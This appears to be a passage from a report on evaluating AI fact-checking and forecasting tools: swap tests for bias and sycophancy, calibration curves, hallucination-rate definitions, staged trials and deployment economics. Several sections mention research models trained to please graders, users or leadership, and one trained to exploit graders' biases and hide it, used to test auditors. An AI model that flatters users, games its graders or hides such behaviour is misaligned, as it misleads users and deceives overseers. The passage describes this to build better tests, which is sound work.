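A tester also needs to know that the test can detect bias. Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of an open model, one to please a grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership, and tested whether their method could tell them apart. When the test documents changed only one authority's preference, all three models responded about equally. The model trained to please the leadership, for example, reasoned that the leadership would support an EU law and followed it. When the documents gave two authorities opposite preferences, the method correctly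 identified all three models on short programming tasks.

Tests of political bias could copy this design. One version of a question could say that Party A supports a policy and Party B opposes it, and a second version could swap their positions. A tool that judges the policy should give the same answer both times, while one that favours Party A would change its answer to match that party's position.

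### Swapping the user's opinion

The same method can measure sycophancy. One version of a question might begin "I've always thought rent control works" and the other "I've always thought rent control fails". Forethought also suggests asking for judgement calls in which one answer would flatter the user, then changing the question so that the other answer would. For instance, a user might describe a quarrel between two flatmates, first as one of them and then as the other.

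The score should be the difference between the two answers. Counting only how often the tool agreed with users would reward a tool that contradicted everyone. The user's words can also contain evidence, which the tool should take into account. If a nurse says she saw a patient react badly to a drug, a fair swap changes her opinion but keeps that observation.

Højmark and colleagues trained a model to please users, and because its bias was known in advance, it is a useful check on this kind of test. In an online discussion of *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a member of the team says the method could be used to study sycophancy or secret loyalties directly, though the team has not explored this much. The Stanford study of news questions added a false detail to each question and found that such effects can be large in commercial models. A false detail isn't quite the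 same as an opinion, but either one in the user's wording pulls the model towards a wrong answer.

### Calibration curves

To draw a calibration curve, a tester groups a tool's answers by their stated confidence, then plots the share of correct answers in each group against that confidence. Perfect calibration is a straight diagonal line. If only 72% of the answers given with 90% confidence were right, the curve falls below the diagonal at that point, and the tool is overconfident there.

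The groups have to be fairly large. If a perfectly calibrated tool calls 100 events 70% likely, the number that happen will often be anywhere from 61 to 79. A tester with only 20 answers in each group can't tell good calibration from bad.

An average can also hide opposite errors. Suppose a tool gives 80% confidence to 200 verdicts on politicians' statements, and 160 of them are right. Its confidence matches its overall accuracy, but it may have been right on 90 of 100 statements by one party and 70 of 100 by the other. The tester should therefore draw separate curves for different parties, subjects and languages.

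Poor calibration is one of the easier faults to fix when there are many questions with known answers. But a correction such as Platt scaling, which forecasting bots use, has to be fitted to those answers, so it doesn't help with conceptual questions. It may also fail on a new subject, where the tool's confidence may be wrong in a different way.

### Every claim a careful reader would take away

Forethought's "pedantic mode" is meant to stop an answer from being even ambiguously false. The test for it extracts every claim a careful reader could reasonably take from an answer and checks each against sources. For example, a reader of the sentence "Studies show that the new bus lane cut journey times by 20%" would conclude that there was more than one study, that the lane caused the change and that typical journeys got 20% shorter. If the source is a single study of one route at rush hour, a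 checker that looks only for the 20% figure will pass the sentence, but this test will find at least two faults.

Long answers rarely pass such a test in full. If each claim is right 98% of the time and errors are independent, an answer with 20 claims is entirely right only 67% of the time. In the GDP.pdf test, for example, models answer questions about long professional documents and get credit only for answers that meet every criterion experts wrote. GPT-6 Astra came first with 33.2% in the results Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September. The test has 1,275 criteria for 100 documents. If each task has about 13 criteria and errors are again independent, a model that met each criterion 92% of the time would get roughly that score.

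Artificial Analysis runs a legal test that gives a document no credit if it contains a single material hallucination, meaning an invented detail that matters, even if the document meets every requirement. This rule suits legal work, where one invented precedent can ruin a good brief, but it would be too harsh for a tool that suggests books.

A tool could pass by saying very little, or by hedging so much that it makes no definite claims. Forethought would therefore also score clarity and thoroughness. Even then, an answer containing only true statements can mislead by leaving things out, as the experiments on conspiracy theories showed. The best test for that may be to question readers afterwards to see whether they understand the subject better.

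### The same question from different people

A tool may adapt its tone and examples to its audience, but it shouldn't change the facts. A tester could check this by asking about the effects of rent control, once as a landlord and once as a tenant, then extracting the factual claims from both answers and looking for contradictions. The tester could also compare what each answer omits, because a tool that tells landlords only about falling investment and tenants only about stable rents leaves out relevant facts for both groups without contradicting itself.

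Forethought proposes that independent evaluators publish how often a tool contradicts itself across contexts and audiences. The evaluators would also look for subtler differences, such as whether the tool gives evasive answers or uses different kinds of sources when a question involves its maker's commercial interests.

These tests need a baseline because chatbots also contradict themselves at random, as Full Fact's daily questions showed. If repeating the same question produces contradictory answers 4% of the time and changing the audience produces them 10% of the time, only the extra six points are due to the audience. The reason may not matter to the user, though, since random bad advice is as dangerous as biased advice for someone with a brain haemorrhage.

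### What a "hallucination rate" measures

When people compare how far they can trust different models, they often look at the hallucination rate. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* measures it with questions that test factual recall in fields such as law, health and business. It uses this formula:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions declined)

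The denominator leaves out every question the model got right, so the rate measures how often a model guesses wrongly when it doesn't know the answer, not how often it is wrong overall. The first two rows of the table are invented examples. The other two use scores that Artificial Analysis published in autumn 2026, along with its net score (the percentage right minus the percentage wrong).

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers as a share of right and wrong ones |
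|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example A | 80 | 12 | 8 | 60% | 13% |
| Example B | 60 | 20 | 20 | 50% | 25% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (maximum effort) | 68 | about 22 | about 10 | about 69% | about 24% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) | about 59 | about 5 | about 37 | 11% | about 7% |

Example A has the higher hallucination rate but makes eight fewer errors per 100 questions, because it gets more questions right. This also happens with real models. In November 2025, The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that Gemini 3 Pro got 53% of the questions right and had a hallucination rate of 88%, while a GPT-5 model got 39% right and had a rate of 81%. Gemini therefore gave about 41 wrong answers per 100 questions and the GPT-5 model about 49.

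The choice between Fable and Carbon depends on how much harm an error does. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses *k* points and declining scores 0, a model should answer only when its chance of being right is above *k*/(1 + *k*). The net score sets *k* at 1, so the threshold is 50%. For a newsroom where an error does nine times as much harm as a right answer does good, the threshold is 90%. Carbon suits that newsroom better because it is more cautious, though staff would have to look up more answers themselves.

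A model could get a perfect hallucination rate by declining every question, so the rate is not much use without the accuracy figure. Artificial Analysis counts the two separately in its overall index of models and gives accuracy twice the weight, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

Organisations use the term "hallucination rate" for different measurements. OpenAI reported a rate of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 12.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Artificial Analysis (2026) used its own test and found rates of 51% and 92% for the same two models. Both found a large improvement, but their percentages aren't comparable. A builder can't use either set of figures to work out how often a claim checker with good retrieval will be wrong, because looking up an answer is a different task from remembering it.

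### Who should do the testing

Developers know their systems best and can test them before anyone else, but they also choose the test conditions and which results to publish. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on a set of unfamiliar puzzles when run with special software, and 62.7% with the test's standard software. A builder who uses the model without the special software should expect performance closer to the lower score.

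Published figures can also change without much explanation. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) compared archived copies of the model's launch page. The listed hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2% within about a day. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimates. Two Stanford researchers told Forlini that the technical document gave barely any details of the test, not even the number of questions, so outsiders couldn't check which figure was more accurate.

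Developers can also test each other's models. Anthropic ran its own safety tests on OpenAI's models, arguing that no single team can think of every useful test. A rival has a strong reason to look for faults but also a reason to exaggerate them, so it should publish enough detail for others to repeat the work.

Independent evaluators can give every company the same test and report the bad results. But they may depend on companies for early access, and those companies decide what they can inspect. Højmark and colleagues could study unfinished versions of o3 only because OpenAI took part. Any group with enough computing power could try the same experiment on an open model, such as the one Højmark and colleagues used to check their method.

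Evaluators need testing as well, because an auditor who can't find a planted fault is unlikely to find one that nobody knows about. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) describe an exercise in which four teams investigated a model that researchers had trained to exploit its graders' biases and hide this. They later released a similar model so that others could practise.

For political tools, opposing camps could each examine the same system. Each has good reason to look for bias against itself and little reason to report bias in its favour, so together they should find more than either would alone. Finnveden suggests that each camp could instead train its own truth-seeking AI, and people could check whether the answers converge. Agreement would be reassuring unless the systems had all learned the same mistake from the same data. A camp that dislikes the results could also reject the test,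 so both should agree on the questions and scoring in advance.

Users notice problems that testers never thought of, because they ask real questions about their own lives. They are much worse at judging whether a fluent answer is true, and many will never learn whether it was right. Testers can therefore use their complaints to find new test cases, but star ratings don't measure accuracy well.

Open code and data let these groups check each other's work. Two research teams used X's public data on Community Notes and reached different conclusions, and outsiders could use the same data to see why. Code alone reveals less about a tool built on a language model, because the important behaviour comes from the model. A full record of the prompts, sources and answers is often more useful in a dispute.

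Developers can train on published test questions, so Artificial Analysis (2025) made only 600 of its original 6,000 questions public. When it launched a new version of the test in October 2026, it compared 86 models' net scores on public and private questions and found an average difference of only 0.2 points, so there was little sign of cheating. Tests also become too easy. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that models take only months to master tests that were supposed to stay hard for years. Regularly changing some of the questions and methods helps with both problems.

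### A staged trial before release

Suppose a public broadcaster wants to give viewers a claim checker before an election that is eight months away. It could combine these tests in five stages:

1. The team runs the tool on several thousand old claims with known answers, about half of them true, and carries out the swap tests. It sets the pass marks beforehand so that nobody can lower them after seeing the results.
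2. The tool checks new claims for two months, but the broadcaster doesn't show its verdicts to the public. Fact-checkers judge a random sample of the same claims without seeing the tool's answers.
3. One group secretly makes a copy of the tool as misleading as it can, and volunteers who have agreed to take part in a deception study try to use it. Finnveden proposes this kind of test for AI forecasts. If the volunteers don't notice, the broadcaster can't rely on viewers to report a tool that has gone wrong.
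4. A random half of several thousand viewers gets the real tool for two months. Both halves then answer questions about the news. If those with the tool do worse, it is misleading them somehow, even if every sentence it writes is accurate.
5. The broadcaster releases the tool to everyone, keeps checking a random sample each week and publishes the errors. It decides in advance what error rate would make it switch the tool off.

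The second stage needs a large sample because serious errors may be rare. If fact-checkers find none in *n* verdicts, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. After 300 verdicts without a serious error, the rate could still be as high as 1%, or 100 serious errors a month for a tool that checks 10,000 claims a month. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes 3,000 verdicts without a serious error. At an hour each, checking them would take one fact-checker well over a year, but a team of ten could finish within the two months.

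The underlying model may change during the trial. GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The broadcaster could switch to the newer model and repeat the first two stages, or keep the version it has tested until after the election. Keeping the tested version is safer so close to an election, because a new model may be more accurate on average and still have a bias the old one didn't. This only works if the old model's error rate is acceptable and the company that runs it doesn't withdraw or alter it.

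## What decides whether the tools are used

A claim checker could pass every stage of the broadcaster's trial and still have little effect, because viewers have to open it and few people look for corrections. Full Fact's *Annual Review 2025* reports that just under 4 million people used the charity's website that year, and that its most popular fact-check had about 104,000 readers. The people who would benefit most are also the hardest to reach. Mark Frankel, Full Fact's head of public affairs, said in an interview that the most engaged people see its work most readily, while the charity is always trying to reach those who are more easily misled (Tobitt, 2026, *Cost cuts and new donors help Full Fact weather loss of £1m*).

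Low use weakens some tools more than others. The woman with the job offer can get the full benefit of a decision coach even if nobody else has heard of it. But a public record of politicians' false claims works partly by discouraging them from lying. With the figures from the earlier model of lying, even when a lie is certain to be exposed, the record deters it only if more than a quarter of voters see the record or hear its findings from journalists.

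Builders have tried to get round this by putting tools into platforms, giving them to experts, selling them to organisations and improving the chatbots people already use.

### Building into a platform

Platforms show people corrections they didn't ask for. Meta reported that more than 200 million people in the United States saw a Community Note on Facebook, Instagram or Threads in July 2026. That is about 50 times as many people as used Full Fact's website in a year, and the difference in population explains only a small part of the gap.

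Several companies have copied X's system. According to ISD's *The trust consensus paradox*, YouTube began a pilot in June 2024, Meta replaced its American fact-checking programme with notes in 2025, and TikTok added a version called Footnotes while keeping its professional fact-checkers. The contributor figures for the three larger programmes measure different things.

| Platform | Contributors | What the figure counts |
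|---|---|---|
| X | 930,000 by December 2024 | People who had written or rated at least one note |
| Meta | 1.4 million by September 2026 | All contributors, active or not |
| TikTok | Nearly 80,000 in July 2025 | Americans who had qualified to take part at launch |

The figure for X comes from *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X*, and the one for TikTok comes from Dexerto's *TikTok launches Footnotes in the US to add context to videos*. TikTok's programme was hard to judge from outside because it launched without a feed of approved notes, which X and Meta both have, according to Indicator's *I reviewed 100 of TikTok's Footnotes so you don't have to*. The reviewer doubted that the feature would be a great success.

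Meta's programme started slowly. In September 2025, Social Media Today reported that Meta had admitted 250,000 contributors, of whom about 70,000 were active. They had written around 15,000 notes, and Meta had displayed 6% of these, or about 900. A year later, Meta reported more than 50,000 notes in total. Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, takes this to mean displayed notes, which would be more than 50 times as many as in September 2025.

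Even so, there is only about one displayed note for every 28 contributors. Mündges compares the 50,000 notes with the 49 million pieces of content that carried a fact-checking label on Meta's platforms in the European Union in 2025. The totals differ mainly because Meta's software copies a fact-checker's label onto matching posts, whereas each copy of a post needs its own note and ratings. This matters a great deal when hundreds of pages automatically publish the same false story.

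A Meta spokesperson, by contrast, told Indicator that on a given day Meta labels twice as many American posts with notes as it did under the old fact-checking programme. The two comparisons seem to count different things. The European labels come to about 135,000 a day, while 50,000 notes in a year and a half is about 90 a day. Meta may be leaving out the copies that its software labelled.

The notes also cover different claims. Indicator's *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact checking* looked at posts that the news agency AFP had fact-checked in the United States since April 2025. Only 3.0% of those on Instagram had a note, compared with 20.5% of those on X. The posts without notes included false claims about children's vaccines and voter fraud. Meta replied, fairly, that its programme is newer and needs time, but the company has already ended the American fact-checking programme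 that covered such claims. Meta also used to show posts to fewer people if a fact-checker rated them "false", which it does not do for posts with notes.

In September 2026 Meta began testing notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America. Contributors can write and rate notes, but the public can't see them yet, and professional fact-checking continues for now. La Nación's *Meta comienza a probar el reemplazo de la verificación de datos* reports that Meta will publish notes and gradually move away from fact-checkers in each country once it is confident the product works. Mündges objects that Meta hasn't said what would count as working, such as how fast notes should appear in an election week.

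Meta had asked its Oversight Board, a body it set up to review its content decisions, which countries to leave out when expanding Community Notes. The Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* recommends leaving out repressive countries with weak civil societies until Meta can show that it protects contributors' identities. It gives the same advice about countries with a history of large disinformation networks, which could coordinate their ratings. Meta's test includes Nicaragua, whose government has jailed and exiled its critics. Because the test is hidden, readers won't see bad notes, but contributors still have to trust Meta with their names.

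### Giving tools to experts

A tool for experts needs far fewer users. Full Fact's software monitors the news, broadcasts and social media for claims worth checking. Full Fact told the Oversight Board that there are more than 200,000 possible claims on any day. The software narrows them down to about 30. Another model estimates which could do the most harm, based on how many people would believe the claim and what they might do as a result.

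Full Fact's annual review reports that 29 organisations in 14 countries used the tools in 2025. The charity's page about its AI work gives a larger figure of "over 40 fact checking organisations" in 30 countries. The two figures may cover different periods, since some users lost access in 2025. Many more people use another tool for professionals, a browser plugin for verifying images and video that AFP helps to maintain. *The Great Retreat* (2026), by the European fact-checkers' network EFCSN, reports that the plugin has 158,000 users.

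The best evidence of what the tools change comes from a trial in Arabic, described in Full Fact's *Strengthening Arab fact checking* (2026). More than 25 organisations used the software, and 15 of them answered surveys before and after.

- Thirteen of the 15 said that the tools made their work much faster, and 13 could monitor more media outlets.
- Twelve could check speeches live, including seven that had not been able to before.
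- Eight could extract the claims from interviews and speeches in under an hour a day. Before the trial, only one had typically spent less than an hour a day on monitoring.

These are users' own reports to the organisation that made the tools, and users who liked the software may have been more willing to answer. The tools also supported a modest number of published fact-checks, just over 145 in four months, or about one and a half per organisation per month. But the time savings seem real, because organisations that lost access complained about returning to monitoring by hand.

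Google stopped funding the fact-checking charity Full Fact. According to Tobitt, more than £1 million of the charity's £2.9 million income in 2024 came from Google or funds that Google supports. Full Fact then cut 11 posts, about a quarter of its staff. It still owns and develops its software, but it now publishes fewer fact-checks.

Many of the fact-checkers who might use these tools are also short of money. PolitiFact's *At GlobalFact, fact-checkers report challenges, resilience* reports that 30 fact-checking outlets closed in 2025 and 10 opened. Reporters' Lab's *2026 census* (2026) still counts nearly 440 projects, more than twice as many as ten years ago, so plenty of people could use such tools, but few can pay much for them.

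Fact-checkers' work also reaches people who never visit their websites. Fact-checkers are the third most cited type of source in proposed notes on X, and notes that cite them are more likely to appear and appear sooner. Full Fact asks the major chatbots about each claim before and after it publishes a check, and finds that nearly all of them use its work within hours, sometimes without credit. This means more people benefit when fact-checkers work faster, but it brings fact-checkers no income, and readers who get the answer from a chatbot have less reason to visit the site and donate.

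### Selling to organisations that can't afford mistakes

A business that loses money from its mistakes has a reason to use tools that catch them. Suppose a law firm has a 2% chance each year of a mistake that costs £5 million, and a tool would catch half of such mistakes. The tool would save the firm £50,000 a year on average, which could pay for a lot of computing and some human checking. Forethought suggests finance, law and healthcare as early markets for this reason.

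A company with paying customers is still at risk if it has only a few. Logically, a British company that used AI to check facts, raised almost £30 million and had contracts with Meta and TikTok, but both stopped working with it. UKTN's *AI fact checker Logically sold off in administration deal* (2025) reports that a company run by a former director then bought its technology and brand in an insolvency sale, which saved more than 50 jobs. Logically's failure suggests that selling fact-checks to platforms is riskier than selling them to firms that lose money on false information, because a platform can decide it no longer wants fact-checks.

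### Who uses machine forecasts, and why people ignore good ones

Financial traders were a natural first market for AI forecasts because they can act on a probability within minutes and learn within weeks whether it made money. Some customers of the start-up Mantic trade on its forecasts, and Cassi sells conditional forecasts to institutions. Documented cases of governments changing a policy because of a machine forecast are much harder to find. Sales figures wouldn't show whether buyers' decisions change, since an organisation can buy forecasts and carry on as before.

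Sometimes it is right to carry on with a plan whatever the forecast. Suppose a ministry can spend £20 million on spare transformers that would prevent a £100 million loss if there is a shortage. It should buy them if the chance of a shortage is above 20%. It currently puts the chance at 30%, so it plans to buy. If a forecasting tool is equally likely to give a figure of 25% or 35%, the ministry will buy either way, so even a perfectly calibrated forecast has no value for this decision.

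Now suppose the tool is equally likely to forecast 10% or 50%. At 50%, the ministry still buys, for £20 million. At 10%, it cancels the purchase and accepts an expected loss of £10 million. The average cost falls from £20 million to £15 million, so the forecast is worth £5 million. Forecasters call this the value of information, and it depends on the decision as much as on the tool's accuracy.

Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, and Metaculus have used this idea to bring forecasts closer to decisions. Their method, integrated strategic forecasting, combines scenario planning with forecasts from a crowd. For the ministry, it would work like this:

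1. Officials agree on the topic, the period and who will use the results.
2. They write several scenarios for the electricity grid and identify what drives each one, such as demand from data centres. They look for early signals, such as longer delivery times, and turn these into questions with clear answers. They keep the questions with the highest value of information.
3. They arrange the questions on a map that links each one to its signal and driver.
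4. Forecasters answer the questions, and the team uses the probabilities and reasons to update the scenarios. If a question has a surprising outcome, the team looks again at its assumptions.
5. The team briefs ministers in time for the next budget or planning round, then repeats the process.

The method addresses two common complaints, that scenarios don't show what is likely and that forecasting questions are too narrow to be useful. AI could make it cheaper by writing questions and updating forecasts every day, and Metaculus has already used AI to draw up one of the maps. But the method is still exploratory, and ministers may still not act on a better briefing.

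Forecasts may also go unused because of office politics. Forethought points out that a tool has to suit the person in the organisation who risks their reputation and budget to introduce it. Suppose a manager gets 1 point of credit whenever the tool is right and 10 points of blame whenever it is wrong. If the tool is right 85% of the time, she loses an average of 0.65 points per forecast, even if the company would gain a lot. She has no reason to support the tool unless its accuracy is above about 91%. The human analyst it replaces may be less accurate, but she won't be blamed for hiring him.

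A trial period could help. If the tool makes forecasts for six months without affecting any decisions, she can show how its record compares with the analysts' before asking anyone to rely on it. Some analysts may oppose the trial because the comparison could embarrass them.

### What became of the fellowship projects

The 2025 fellowship lasted twelve weeks, and the Future of Life Foundation's *FLF Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning* called for pilot projects, so it is unreasonable to expect many finished products.

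Several of the projects were continuing, some with the foundation's support, according to a later reply to a reader on Forethought's newsletter. The reply gave Deep Future, the scenario-planning agent, as an example of a concrete project. The organisers were still considering further fellowships.

This is a respectable result for a first attempt, but it reflects whether the builders kept going more than whether anyone used what they built. User numbers would be a better measure, but the reply doesn't include any. Even then, a few people who came back every week could be a more encouraging sign than thousands who tried a demonstration once.

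### Advertising and control of access

Platforms funded by advertising can lose money when they correct posts. EFCSN cites a study of six platforms in four European countries, in which low-credibility accounts got up to eight times as much engagement per follower as credible ones on YouTube, and up to seven times as much on Facebook. Science Feedback's *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe* adds that platforms pay accounts that repeatedly mislead people, which helps those accounts stay in business.

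Suppose a false post would get another million views, the platform earns $5 per thousand views, and a note cuts the views by 40%. The note costs a few cents to write and up to $2,000 in lost advertising. The real loss is smaller, because most users will see an advertisement on another post instead. This financial incentive is clearly not decisive, since X depends on advertising and has still expanded its notes, and AI now writes more than half of those it displays.

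Recommenders that choose what users will later be glad to have seen face a stronger form of the same conflict, because they change the whole feed. Forethought sees two ways to build them, either as an add-on that filters an existing feed, which the platform may block, or as a new platform, which has to attract both readers and writers. If enough users left for a healthier feed, the large platforms would have a reason to improve theirs.

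Outside tools also need data that platforms control. Full Fact reports that Mozilla, EFCSN and others asked platforms for a list of the 1,000 most-viewed public posts in each EU country, and the platforms refused. Without such a list, a claim checker can spend its budget on rumours that hardly anyone has seen. Companies can also withdraw voluntary promises. EFCSN reports that YouTube, Google Search, Bing Search and LinkedIn dropped all their fact-checking commitments under the EU's code on disinformation just as the code was becoming part of the EU's legal framework for platforms.

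### Lawsuits, false alarms and cost

A company may face a defamation claim if its tool produces a statement that a named person lied, though the risk varies by country. In England, a publisher who defends a damaging statement as true has to prove that it is. In the United States, a public figure has to prove that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. It isn't obvious how to apply that test to a language model, which has no knowledge in the ordinary sense, so a court might look at what the company knew about the model's error rate.

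Even rare lawsuits can cost more than the checking. Suppose a reliability tracker publishes 100,000 verdicts a year and 1% of them wrongly accuse someone. If one in 500 of those 1,000 people sues and each case costs £200,000, the legal bill is £400,000, or £4 per verdict, while the AI's work on each verdict might cost a few pence. A large company can afford this, but a charity may decide not to track rich people who are likely to sue, even though they are often the people most worth tracking.

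A tool's design can reduce its maker's risk of being sued. Showing a politician's claim next to the official figure is a narrower statement than calling her dishonest, and readers can check it. The maker can also offer a quick way to appeal and have a person review the most damaging verdicts. These measures add to the cost, but they would improve the tool even without the threat of a lawsuit.

Another problem is that users can switch off tools that interrupt them. The rhetoric highlighter described earlier produced about 29 wrong flags an hour. If each wrong flag made 2% of the remaining users turn it off, 44% would be gone after an hour. With a tenth as many wrong flags, about 6% would be gone. Forethought concludes that some tools have to be very good before there is much demand for them, and suggests building their components now and releasing the full product later. That is difficult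 for a start-up, which has to pay its staff in the meantime.

Falling model prices will make tools cheaper to run, but someone will still have to pay the people who adapt them to other languages. For the Arabic trial, fact-checkers had to label examples in standard Arabic and regional dialects so that the software could recognise claims. The languages that need this work may offer the least revenue and have the fewest alternative tools.

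### What people say about trust and what they do

Surveys of trust are a poor guide to whether people will use AI. Half of the American teenagers surveyed in 2025 distrusted AI's advice, yet a third had discussed serious matters with it instead of with a person. The teenagers in these two groups could be different, but most people in the British trial of personal advice also said they had followed the chatbot's suggestions.

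People also heed warnings more than their opinions might suggest. Full Fact cites Meta figures showing that users abandoned 46% of attempts to share posts with a fact-checking label, and that 95% did not click to see content labelled false. On TikTok, according to EFCSN, users cancelled 31% of shares after a warning that the content was unverified. The warnings did not cause all of this, since some people would have changed their minds anyway. Full Fact also cites research in which labels reduced belief and sharing even among people who distrusted the source, perhaps because a label works as a social signal.

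Trust seems to have more influence on which tool people choose. A reader of Forethought's newsletter worried that half the public would see any such tool as left-wing and the other half as right-wing, even if it were perfectly fair. They proposed a separate language model whose training data anyone could inspect. The headline experiments described earlier partly support the reader's worry, since politics affected which chatbot people chose much more than how they treated its verdicts on false headlines.

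Open training data would help experts look for bias. It probably wouldn't persuade many voters, who are unlikely to inspect it, and a separately trained model might be less accurate than the best commercial ones. Showing the same correction in several tools that different groups already use may be more effective. Builders who want to know whether people trust a tool should watch what users do when it disagrees with them, and whether those users come back.

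### Can dedicated tools beat general chatbots?

The main argument for chatbots is that people already have them open, while the makers of a dedicated tool have to persuade people to install it, learn to use it and remember it at the right moment. Trust lock-in, where people stay with the tools they already trust, could make it harder every year to get them to switch.

Chatbots also improve quickly without any effort from their users. The best forecasting scaffolds improved forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models, so a specialised forecaster that doesn't improve can lose its lead within a year. In Microsoft's medical study, the specialised system scored only about four percentage points higher on the difficult cases than GPT-5 with a short prompt, and few patients would switch products for that difference.

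Specialised tools can run on the new models too, and the scaffold may keep adding something if the builder switches models whenever a better one comes out. More importantly, a chat window doesn't suit some tasks. Full Fact's tools monitor hours of speeches and broadcasts before anyone has a question to ask, and five of the 15 organisations surveyed in the Arabic trial made them their main way of finding claims. A Community Note reaches people who don't suspect that a post is misleading. A guardian angel has to see a draft email before the user sends it.

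A company that sells a decision coach to hospitals also has less reason than a chatbot company to train on quick ratings, because it could earn more if decisions turn out well months later. But this advantage depends more on the business model than on the size of the product.

Dedicated tools are therefore most likely to be used for tasks that require continuous monitoring, special data or integration into someone else's software. For a single question with a single answer, such as whether a photograph is old, most people will probably use a chatbot, and a builder might do more good by improving the chatbot's answers.

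Changing ChatGPT is attractive because so many people use it. Suppose a dedicated tool has 100,000 users and prevents 20,000 bad decisions a year. A change to ChatGPT, which has 1.2 billion weekly users, would do as much good if it prevented one bad decision a year for every 60,000 of them. But outsiders can't make the change themselves. If a change would prevent one bad decision a year per 1,000 users, it would prevent 1.2 million in total. A campaign with a 1% chance of getting the company to adopt it would therefore prevent an expected 12,000 bad decisions a year, fewer than the dedicated tool. With a 2% chance, it would prevent an expected 24,000, which is more.

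Companies don't always respond to such pressure. Full Fact repeatedly sent Google evidence of errors in its AI Overviews, with detailed suggestions, but had not heard what Google would do about them by the time the charity wrote to the Oversight Board. Full Fact is now trying a public comparison instead. Tobitt reports that an American foundation has given it £400,000 for the first year of a benchmark that will score language models on accuracy, transparency about sources, timeliness, consistency and balance. A poor score is harder for a company to ignore than a private complaint if customers can see that a competitor did better.
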